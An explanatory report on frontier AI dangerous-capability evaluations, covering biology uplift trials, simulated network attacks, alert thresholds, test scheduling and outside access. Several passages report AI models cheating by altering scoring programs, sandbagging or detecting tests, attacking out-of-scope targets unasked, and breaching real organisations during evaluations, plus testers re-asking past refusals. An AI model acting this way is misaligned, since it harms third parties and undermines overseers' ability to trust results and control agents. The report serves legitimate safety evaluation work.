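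**Removing safeguards** lets testers measure what a model can do even when it would normally refuse. OpenAI gave the experts in its study a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version, and about 10% of their conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with 1% for the experts. A tester who counts refusals as failures will underestimate a model that could have done the tasks it refused. The safeguards need a separate test, because people may find ways round them. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

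These methods still give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple techniques that worked across all their tests, and someone who concentrated on a single task might get better results from the same model.

### Biology: from written answers to laboratory work

OpenAI intended its 2024 study as a possible "tripwire", a test to show when a model needs caution and further testing. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half had only the internet. Everyone wrote answers to five research tasks that covered a biological attack from planning to execution. Specialists scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

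With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with 25 people in each group the study could detect only very large effects. GPT-4 also had no tools, which may have limited its performance. OpenAI concluded that the model gave at most a mild improvement in access to information, but it had no agreed figure for how much improvement would be dangerous, so the study had no threshold for raising a warning.

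The larger weakness was that the participants only wrote about laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested the work itself in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. The participants had to practise measuring liquids, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus and measure genetic material. Together, the tasks represented the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus not known to cause disease.

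The laboratory staff gave safety training but no scientific instruction, and participants had to find the right materials in a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly gave 77 people access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but not language models. The researchers registered in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. They later lowered the pass mark for virus production, but before they knew which results belonged to which group.

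| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the advantage in growing cells came close. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the group with models reached the step. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models may therefore have helped moderately or not at all, but a large effect is unlikely for these models and users.

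The trial gave little information about its main measure because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. At the 6.6% they observed, they would have needed about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Counting intermediate steps would cost less than recruiting that many people, and a future trial could make those steps its main measure from the start.

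People also have to know how to get help from a model. The participants had four hours of training in using language models, yet 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture to one. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and a novice may not notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case, because later models make fewer such errors and users are gaining experience. The trial is now most useful as a baseline for comparison if the experiment is repeated with a 2026 model.

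### Cybersecurity: a 32-step attack on a simulated network

AISI's long cyber test, called The Last Ones, needs no human participants. The agent starts without any passwords inside a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It must find weaknesses, steal login details, move from machine to machine and finally reach a protected database. The designers divided the route into 32 steps and estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens.

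The results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (April 2026) | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 3 of 10 | – |
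| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives an earlier result of 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, differences of this size could be chance. The change from no successes to several is more informative, and the number of steps completed gave some warning of it. Opus 4.6 never finished, but it got halfway on average, so a tester could see that a better model might soon complete the route. A test that recorded only success or failure would have shown no progress until Mythos Preview.

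Whether testers saw the capability depended on the token limit. No model completed the attack with a limit below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million to save money would have reported zero completions for every model in the table.

An attacker doesn't need a reliable model. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. Ten attempts would cost $850 at the $85 AISI paid for a full run with Opus 4.6. On a real network, though, the first failed attempt might alert the owner.

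The simulation has no defenders, lacks much of the protective software that companies use, and doesn't penalise the agent for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report for RAND by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), argues that tests now need people who actively detect and counter the attack. Such tests cost much more, and their results depend partly on how good the defenders are. In Irregular's short tasks, evasion was the skill that hardly improved from GPT-5.6 Sol (51%) to GPT-6 Astra (52%), so a test with defenders might produce a very different ranking from one without them.

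A long chain of steps can also hide a model's ability to do the later ones. AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, tests attacks on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching that equipment, so AISI drew no conclusion about its ability to attack it. The newer version completed the whole route in 3 of 10 attempts. Testers could avoid such gaps by starting some attempts with the earlier steps already done.

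Repeating the test on open-weight models shows how soon anyone will be able to download a model with a similar ability. On this test, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released about seven months earlier in November 2025.

### AI research: a test against human researchers

A model that speeds up AI research could be dangerous even without an attacker, because its developer might use it to build more powerful systems faster than anyone can test them. The following design uses the example model and invented results.

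Evaluators first need to find out which part of research to test. Suppose the developer's researchers spend 40% of their time writing and repairing code, 20% waiting for experiments to run, and 40% deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If the model makes coding ten times as fast, research takes 4 + 20 + 40 = 64% of the original time, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. If the model also halves the time needed for decisions and interpretation, the total falls to 44% and research goes about 2.3 times as fast. A coding test would miss that second gain, so the task should require the model to choose its own experiments.

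The tester therefore gives the model a program that trains a small language model in 100 minutes and asks for a version that reaches the same loss sooner. The model has a fixed amount of chip time and must decide how to spend it. Six researchers attempt the same task for 40 hours each, and their median result is 40 minutes, a speed-up of 2.5. The score is

ln(model's speed-up) ÷ ln(researchers' median speed-up)

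so that 0 means no improvement and 1, as on RE-Bench, means matching human experts. To prevent cheating, the tester runs each finished program on a machine the model can't reach and measures the loss on text that it hasn't seen.

In five attempts, the model gets the training time to 100, 63, 50, 45 and 40 minutes, for scores of 0, 0.50, 0.76, 0.87 and 1.0. The median of 0.76 describes a typical attempt. But a company can run all five versions and keep the fastest, so the best score of 1.0 is closer to what the model would contribute in practice. The tester should report both, and give the number of attempts alongside the best score.

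Such long tasks need a very large token limit. AISI finds that an agent uses millions of tokens on work that takes a person an hour, and can use billions on a week's work. A billion tokens would cost about $850 at the price AISI paid for Opus 4.6. At a billion tokens per attempt, five attempts at each of ten tasks would cost about $42,500, plus the chip time for the experiments. The human comparison would cost far more. Six researchers spending 40 hours on each of ten tasks would work 2,400 hours, which comes to $240,000 at $100 an hour. But the human comparison doesn't require the new model, so the developer can finish it before training ends and reuse the results for later models.

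## Interpreting evaluation results and setting alert thresholds

A result such as 3 successes in 10 attempts is hard to act on until somebody has decided how much ability is too much. A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer or an authority has said requires stronger safeguards. An alert threshold is a lower level, at which the developer must begin further testing or preparation so that those safeguards are ready in time.

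### Why the thresholds describe capabilities

Regulators in other industries set limits on risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below 1 in a million.

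Nobody has enough data to estimate AI risks precisely, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and base its decisions mainly on those thresholds.

The novice in the previous section had a 1.35% chance of completing a four-stage route to harm, and a 5% chance of getting through the third stage. Suppose a government decides that no model may more than double the overall chance. A model that helps only with the third stage would then cross the capability threshold if novices using it got through that stage more than 10% of the time.

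Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the company's estimates of harm as highly uncertain and treats them as a rough guide to which scenarios deserve priority. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls capability thresholds a compromise because they track risk more closely than compute does and are easier to measure than risk itself. It leaves open how a company should determine that a model has crossed one.

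### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

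This definition contains no test score, so OpenAI's staff compare the results with it and decide, with experts' help, whether the model fits. The definition may soon change. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, many of which dated from 2023.

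Anthropic leaves even more to judgement. Its original policy required particular safeguards at each capability level, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists capability thresholds, including one for models that help people with basic scientific training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. But Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It relies on written arguments about overall risk, which it publishes in regular Risk Reports.

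The policy's most precise threshold is for AI research. A model crosses it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if models' effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year through better methods and more compute, it would grow 81-fold. The new rate must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

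This threshold is far more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity. The example model in the previous section, which made research 2.3 times as fast, wouldn't necessarily meet it, because progress also depends on compute. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure, and an alert threshold would be one of these.

People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes an OpenAI proposal, from about the start of December 2026, to base common thresholds for all companies on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the training loss, so the predicted losses of 1.82 and 1.78 from the forecasting section correspond to perplexities of about 6.2 and 5.9. Like loss, it can therefore fall without showing which abilities have improved. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει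 όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their values and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

### Google's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google looks for the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets each level at the minimum ability a model would need to do so. It also sets an alert threshold below each level, meant to show when a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. Test results, expert opinion and other information can all trigger an alert.

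After an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, consults experts and prepares a response, usually stronger safeguards. If the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may revise the alert threshold instead. Revising it makes sense after a false alarm, but it also lets a company change a threshold that a model has already crossed, so the company should publish any change and the reasons for it.

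In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. A model that reaches one of these levels already poses a risk that needs attention, whereas a model can trigger an alert while it still poses little risk.

In a model card passage reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, which had also reached the threshold, but it still didn't give attackers enough help to meet the critical level. Google kept its safeguards in place.

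The second alert was less informative than the first. It showed that ability had risen, but not whether the new model had covered a tenth or nine-tenths of the remaining distance to the critical level. An additional alert threshold closer to that level would have distinguished the two cases.

### Calculating the margin

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would stop a project. The size of the buffer depends on how fast models improve and how long people need to react.

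Suppose a developer's newest model scores just below the alert threshold, so nobody does anything. The next test comes one test interval later. That test sets off the alert, and the developer then needs some time to prepare its safeguards. Its models keep improving throughout. If their ability doubles at a steady rate, it grows over the whole period by a factor of

2^((test interval + preparation time) ÷ doubling time)

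The safeguards will be ready in time only if the capability threshold is at least this many times higher than the alert threshold, so

alert level = capability threshold ÷ 2^((test interval + preparation time) ÷ doubling time)

If tests run every 3 months, preparation takes 2 months and the time horizon doubles every 4 months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(5/4), or about 2.4, over the combined 5 months. A capability threshold at a time horizon of 16 hours then needs an alert at about 6.7 hours. If the horizon doubles every 7 months instead, the factor is 1.6 and the alert can be set at 9.8 hours.

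| Test interval | Preparation time | Alert level if ability doubles every 4 months | Alert level if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 9.5 hours | 11.9 hours |
| 3 months | 2 months | 6.7 hours | 9.8 hours |
| 6 months | 2 months | 4.0 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 3 months | 6 months | 3.4 hours | 6.6 hours |

The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate how much time an alert threshold leaves to prepare. In the forecasting example, the alert threshold was eight hours for cyber tasks and the doubling time was 4.5 months. If that developer's capability threshold is 16 hours, the two thresholds are one doubling, or 4.5 months, apart. With tests every three months, this leaves six weeks to prepare.

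Overestimating the doubling time can use up the whole margin. Suppose a developer assumes 7 months and sets the alert at 9.8 hours, but ability doubles every 4 months. If a model scores just below the alert, its successor will reach 16 hours about 2.9 months later, slightly before the next test. The developer would therefore not start preparing safeguards until it already needed them.

The formula assumes steady growth, but capability rises in jumps as new models arrive. The time horizon METR measured at least tripled in about four months between Claude Opus 4.5 and an early Claude Mythos Preview. A margin of 2.4, sized for five months of growth, would not have covered that increase. Google's framework allows for this by letting the company test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress speeds up.

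It also assumes that results are available on the day of the test and that preparation starts at once. If analysis takes a month, the developer should add that month to the test interval. If preparation means recruiting security staff or warning thousands of companies, two months may be far too short.

Finally, the formula treats the measured ability as correct. A tester who thinks a determined attacker could get the model to reach 1.5 times the measured horizon should divide the alert level by another 1.5, which lowers it from 6.7 hours to 4.5. The formula also relies on a measure that can keep doubling, such as a time horizon. Percentage scores can't exceed 100%, so a developer that uses them should first convert them to a measure without a ceiling.

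### What ten attempts can establish

Chance alone can put a result on either side of a threshold. If a model's true success rate on a task is *p*, the probability that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If a model fails all 10 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it fails all of 100 attempts, the upper limit falls to 3%.

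Three successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from roughly 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in about one test in 40, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. These calculations treat the attempts as independent and apply only to the task, tools and token limit in the test, so they don't cover the further uncertainty about whether other tasks would give the same result.

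This uncertainty also affects comparisons between models. On the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, Claude Opus 4.6 had no successes and the two versions of Mythos Preview had three and six. If two models were equally good and had three successes between them, the newer one would get all three about 11% of the time, so the difference between zero and three could easily be luck. With six successes between them, the newer one would get all six 0.5% of the time.

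### False alarms and missed alarms

A false alarm is an alert for a model that is not close to the capability threshold, and a missed alarm is the absence of an alert for a model that is. For a fixed number of attempts, changing the alert rule to reduce one kind of error increases the other. In the table, a model with a true success rate of 30% should trigger the alert, and one with a rate of 5% should not.

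| Rule for raising the alert | Chance of a false alarm at a true rate of 5% | Chance of a missed alarm at a true rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 10 | 40% | 3% |
| At least 3 successes in 10 | 1% | 38% |
| At least 6 successes in 40 | 1% | 1% |

More attempts reduce both errors. At the $85 per attempt mentioned earlier, going from 10 attempts to 40 adds about $2,550, which is trivial next to the cost of training a frontier model. Repeating an eight-week laboratory trial four times is much harder, so testers in biology often have to choose which error to accept.

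An alert threshold should usually be set low enough to catch most dangerous models, even if this causes more false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models tested have a true success rate of 30% on a dangerous task, and the other 90 have a rate of 5%. A rule that raises an alarm when a model succeeds at least once in 10 attempts would raise about 46 alarms, of which only about 10 would be correct. This is usually acceptable for an alert, because a false alarm leads to some further testing, while a missed one could mean that a company releases a dangerous model without safeguards. The same rule would be a poor way to decide on an expensive or permanent restriction. Staff may also stop taking alarms seriously if most of them are false.

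### "Cannot rule out" and "has"

Suppose the capability threshold is a 50% success rate on the simulated attack. If the model succeeds in 0 of 10 attempts, the upper limit on its success rate is 26%, so a tester can rule out that it has crossed the threshold in that test. If it succeeds in 9 of 10, the range is roughly 55% to nearly 100%, so the tester can say that it has crossed the threshold. If it succeeds in 3 of 10, the range includes 50%, so the tester cannot rule out that it has crossed the threshold.

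The phrase "cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence as well as the model. A tester who makes only two attempts and sees both fail can't rule out a success rate of 78%. The phrase may mean that a model did alarmingly well or that nobody tested it properly, so a company that uses it should publish the results behind it.

OpenAI used the phrase about its model Astra and the Critical cyber level in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that this was a preliminary assessment and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. After more tests, OpenAI classified it as Critical in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. OpenAI was right to tighten security in August, before the classification, because waiting for certainty would have used up the time that the early result provided.

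### When the score itself is misleading

Running more attempts doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Faults in a test can make a model look weaker than it is, which can cause missed alarms, or stronger, which can cause false ones.

Weak elicitation makes evaluations underestimate what a model can do. A higher token limit raised the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of the best models' cyber time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. With an alert threshold of 6.7 hours, only the higher limit would have triggered an alert for the same models. Google says its assessments need to be conservative because others may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities. It makes an exception for AI research because it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does. For those assessments, it also uses evidence of how much its models speed up its own work.

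Leaked test items inflate scores, a problem OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Suppose 20 of a test's 100 tasks have leaked, and a model solves all of them but only 30% of the rest. It scores 44% and crosses a 40% alert threshold, although its real rate is 30%. Testers can check for this by comparing scores on old tasks with scores on new, unpublished ones.

**Saturated tests** can't distinguish between strong models. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on Irregular's short network attacks, so its successor can't score higher, however much more capable it is. METR's time-horizon test has a similar limit at 16 hours. A developer with a capability threshold of 16 hours couldn't use that test to tell whether a model was slightly or far above it, but could still use it for an alert threshold of 6.7 hours. One advantage of alert thresholds is that a test can still measure the lower level reliably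 when it no longer works at the higher one.

Tasks that are easier than real attacks make models look more dangerous than they are. A complete attack on an undefended simulated network can justify an alert, but it can't establish that a model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical capability, which refers to well-protected targets.

Cheating makes the score ambiguous. A model cheats when it gets credit for a task without doing it, for example by finding the answers or changing the scoring program. Suppose a model succeeds honestly in 8 of 20 attempts, cheats in 6 and fails in 6. Its success rate is 70% if the tester counts cheating as success, 40% if cheating counts as failure, and 57% if those attempts are discarded. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, but nobody knows whether that's true.

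METR ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It gave three values for the model's time horizon instead of one and did not consider them robust. When the treatment of cheating decides whether a model has reached an alert threshold, the cautious choice is to use the highest value and repeat the test with the loophole closed. The cheating itself may also be evidence of capability. For example, a model that breaks into the scoring program during a cyber test has shown some hacking skill.

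Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, or do badly on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers both possibilities in its assessment of weapons risks. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that this model shows much more awareness of being tested, but that the evidence on how much this affects the results is mixed. Until testers know more, they have less reason to trust a low score from such a model than a high one.

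### The dispute over what a passed test proves

Critics of evaluations argue that a test can show that a model is dangerous but never that it is safe. If a model fails to break into a network, the test shows only that it failed with the prompts, tools and number of tokens it was given. Someone may find a better method after release, as happened when people found that GPT-3 did better if prompted to reason step by step. Companies still treat a failure as reassurance. Under Google's framework, the risk of further development and deployment counts as acceptable if a model has reached none of the company's capability levels.

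Koessler and colleagues also warn that limits on risk could encourage companies to produce artificially low risk estimates. Companies face the same temptation when they design, run and interpret their own capability tests. An article in the newsletter frontierrisk, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the 2026 version of the framework an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

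Defenders of dangerous-capability evaluations agree that no test can prove a model safe, but argue that decisions rarely need proof. A failed attempt to elicit a dangerous capability indicates a limit on what people with similar skill and money can do with the model, at least for now. Setting the alert threshold below the dangerous level leaves a margin for better elicitation methods and a more capable next model. A company can also combine test results with other evidence, such as outside evaluations, expert judgement and user monitoring.

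The value of that combination depends on whether the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. Each kind of evidence would reveal the capability 80% of the time if it existed, and would raise a false alarm 10% of the time if it didn't. One reassuring result lowers the probability to about 9%, and three independent ones lower it to about 0.5%. But if all three would miss the capability for the same reason, for instance because nobody has yet found the right way to prompt the model, the probability stays at about 9%.

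The defenders' reply is convincing for models far below a threshold. A model with a time horizon of one hour would need a sixteenfold improvement to reach 16 hours, more than better prompts are likely to provide. The reply is weaker for models near the threshold, because a modest error in the test could change the result. Google has already reached this point in some areas. According to thezvi, Google's assessment of Gemini 4 Argon could not rule out that the model had reached several thresholds.

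A developer in that position has to show that its safeguards work even if the model has the capability. Anthropic expects its own arguments about models that might sabotage their developer's work to change in this way. At first, a developer may be able to rely mostly on the model's limited abilities. Later, it will also need to restrict what the model can access, monitor the model, and offer evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive people. Anthropic adds that by then AI systems may do much of the research behind the assessment, so a developer would have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence.

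OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are complete, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used by aviation and nuclear power companies. OpenAI treats safety cases as a goal because each new level of AI capability brings complications that are hard to foresee. Someone must also judge whether an argument is good enough. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks it is probably best for third parties to decide.

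## Scheduling tests and giving outside evaluators access

An evaluation is most useful while the developer can still act on the result. Testing early leaves time to change the model, but evaluators see only an unfinished version. If they wait for the finished model, staff or customers may already be using it.

### Five moments for a test

The table compares five moments, using the schedule from the example run. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training.

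| Moment | Day in the example | What the developer gains | Why the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| At checkpoints during pre-training | 25, 50 and 75 | It can still change the data, the method or the length of the run | The copy has had no post-training and uses tools badly |
| After a set increase in compute or capability | 3, 12 and 47, for a test at 10^25 FLOP and after each fourfold increase | It tests when the model has changed most | A rule based on compute can miss gains from post-training |
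| Before internal deployment | By 160 | Staff have not yet given the model access to company systems | The developer may go on training the model afterwards |
| Before limited release | By 190 | It can test a nearly final version with its tools | Safeguards can hide what the model could do without them |
| Before public release | By 220 | It has the final version and the experience of early customers | Ordinary customers rarely try what an attacker would |

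The rule in the second row leaves a long gap in required testing. The next fourfold increase would come at 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which the example run never reaches, so the last required test falls on day 47. The model then goes another 113 days without a required test before staff start using it, and all of its post-training happens in that time. A developer that uses such a rule also needs a time limit or a trigger based on quick, frequent tests.

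A checkpoint usually looks weaker than the finished model will be. A base model may have the knowledge for a long task but lose track of the instructions. Developers also tend to make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pre-training, which often improves the model noticeably, so a copy saved on day 75 can seem further behind than it is.

The developer can partly correct for this by using results from its previous model. Suppose that model had a cyber time horizon of 1.6 hours at the day-75 checkpoint and 4 hours when finished, a 2.5-fold increase. If the new model's day-75 checkpoint reaches 4 hours, it looks safely below the eight-hour alert threshold, but multiplying by the same 2.5 gives 10 hours for the finished model. The true figure could be even higher if the new model will get much more practice at breaking into networks. Fine-tuning the checkpoint briefly before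 the test would correct for the problem more directly.

Developers' frameworks in 2026 commit them more firmly to having safeguards ready than to testing on particular dates. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, so it has to look for Critical abilities during training. Google can test more often if progress speeds up, and Anthropic does part of its assessment on a regular schedule through its Risk Reports. In September, OpenAI proposed a safety document before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, which would tie assessment to the run.

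If the example developer counts only release to outside users as "deployment", it could meet a promise to test before deployment by testing on day 189, when its own staff had already been using the model for a month.

### Incidents before release

A deadline of public release would be too late even if companies never used their models internally, because a model with tools can do damage during training or testing. This happened several times in 2026.

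Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated separately and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

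Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. One of the three models involved was internal (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). By 10 September, CBS News had reported a fourth hacking incident at the company.

The Australian case took longest to become public. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to files in a government health data portal used for Medicare. Australian officials disclosed this on 23 September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

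The Hugging Face and Anthropic breaches happened during evaluations, so adding more tests before release would not by itself have prevented them. A test of hacking ability gives a model tools and a reason to attack something. The developer therefore has to check the test environment first, and scheduling an evaluation early means scheduling that check even earlier. Testing less would be a poor response, because the developer would then discover the same ability after customers already had the model.

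### The practices of 16 October

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, 2026). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with that term in official communications. The same documents refer to CAISI as CAISSI.

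The ten practices are voluntary and cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They concern what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The Hugging Face breach would presumably count, because permission to hack a test system does not extend to a real company. Actions that an attacker tricks the agent into taking with hidden instructions don't count on their own, because the agencies treat them as instructed. The practices also cover near-misses, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes as events that nearly became incidents or foreseeably could have.

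The most important scheduling advice is to carry out a structured risk assessment before any training run, evaluation or deployment, and to start only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Developers should design their controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in them. They should also have people and AI systems try to defeat the controls first, and bring in outside auditors. Before restarting agents after an incident, they should confirm that monitoring, shutdown mechanisms and the other barriers work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

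In the example run, this would mean assessments before day 1, before the first tests with tools on day 25, and before staff get the model on day 160. The weakness is that the leaders who decide whether the risk is acceptable also want the run to continue. Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

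### What outside testers receive

CAISI and the UK's AISI test models before release under agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the tests. Developers also give AISI access voluntarily. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic did not give it access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

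**Reduced safeguards** keep refusals and filters from hiding the model's ability. AISI tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests, switched off. In 29.2% of runs in a full simulation, the model attacked targets outside its task, without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3% (The Next Web, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*). These figures don't show how often a customer's copy would do this, but they are a reason to contain the model carefully before testing it again.

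**Classified testing** lets a government test a model against secrets that no company has, such as unpublished flaws in the government's own networks. But the developer may learn little more than the conclusion, and other scientists can't check it.

The time available determines which tests are possible. In the example notice, outside testers get two weeks. They could make 40 attempts at AISI's simulated network, many of them at once, for about $3,400 at the price mentioned earlier. But an eight-week laboratory trial with novices would not fit even into 30 days. Biology testers would have to start with an unfinished copy of the model, or rely on a trial of an older model and judge how much better the new one is.

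Preparation can also take up part of the two weeks. If setting up a secure connection takes five days, testers have nine left. If the developer then sends an improved version on day 10, the earlier results apply to a version that won't be released. An access agreement should therefore require the developer either to keep the version unchanged during testing, or to report changes and give testers time to repeat a sample of the tasks.

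**Publication** depends on the agreement, and the public often learns of results late. AISI reported its Astra results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began giving customers the model. Some findings have to stay secret because describing a successful attack could help someone repeat it. But even when a tester withholds the score, it could normally publish how many days it had, which version it tested, whether the safeguards were off and how many tokens each attempt could use. These details would let readers judge how thorough the test was.

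### Executive Order 14409

The current American federal scheme comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The text is in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for access. The order describes the following process:

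1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, in consultation with other officials. The classified benchmark determines how much cyber capability a model must have to be covered.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
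4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that the operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

If the example developer's selected customers are the trusted partners, the government has the finished model from day 160 to day 190. That access is early compared with public release, but it begins on the same day staff start using the model. Step 1 could give a warning much sooner, because it applies to models still under development. A developer that asked on day 75 would give officials 85 days' notice before they received the finished model.

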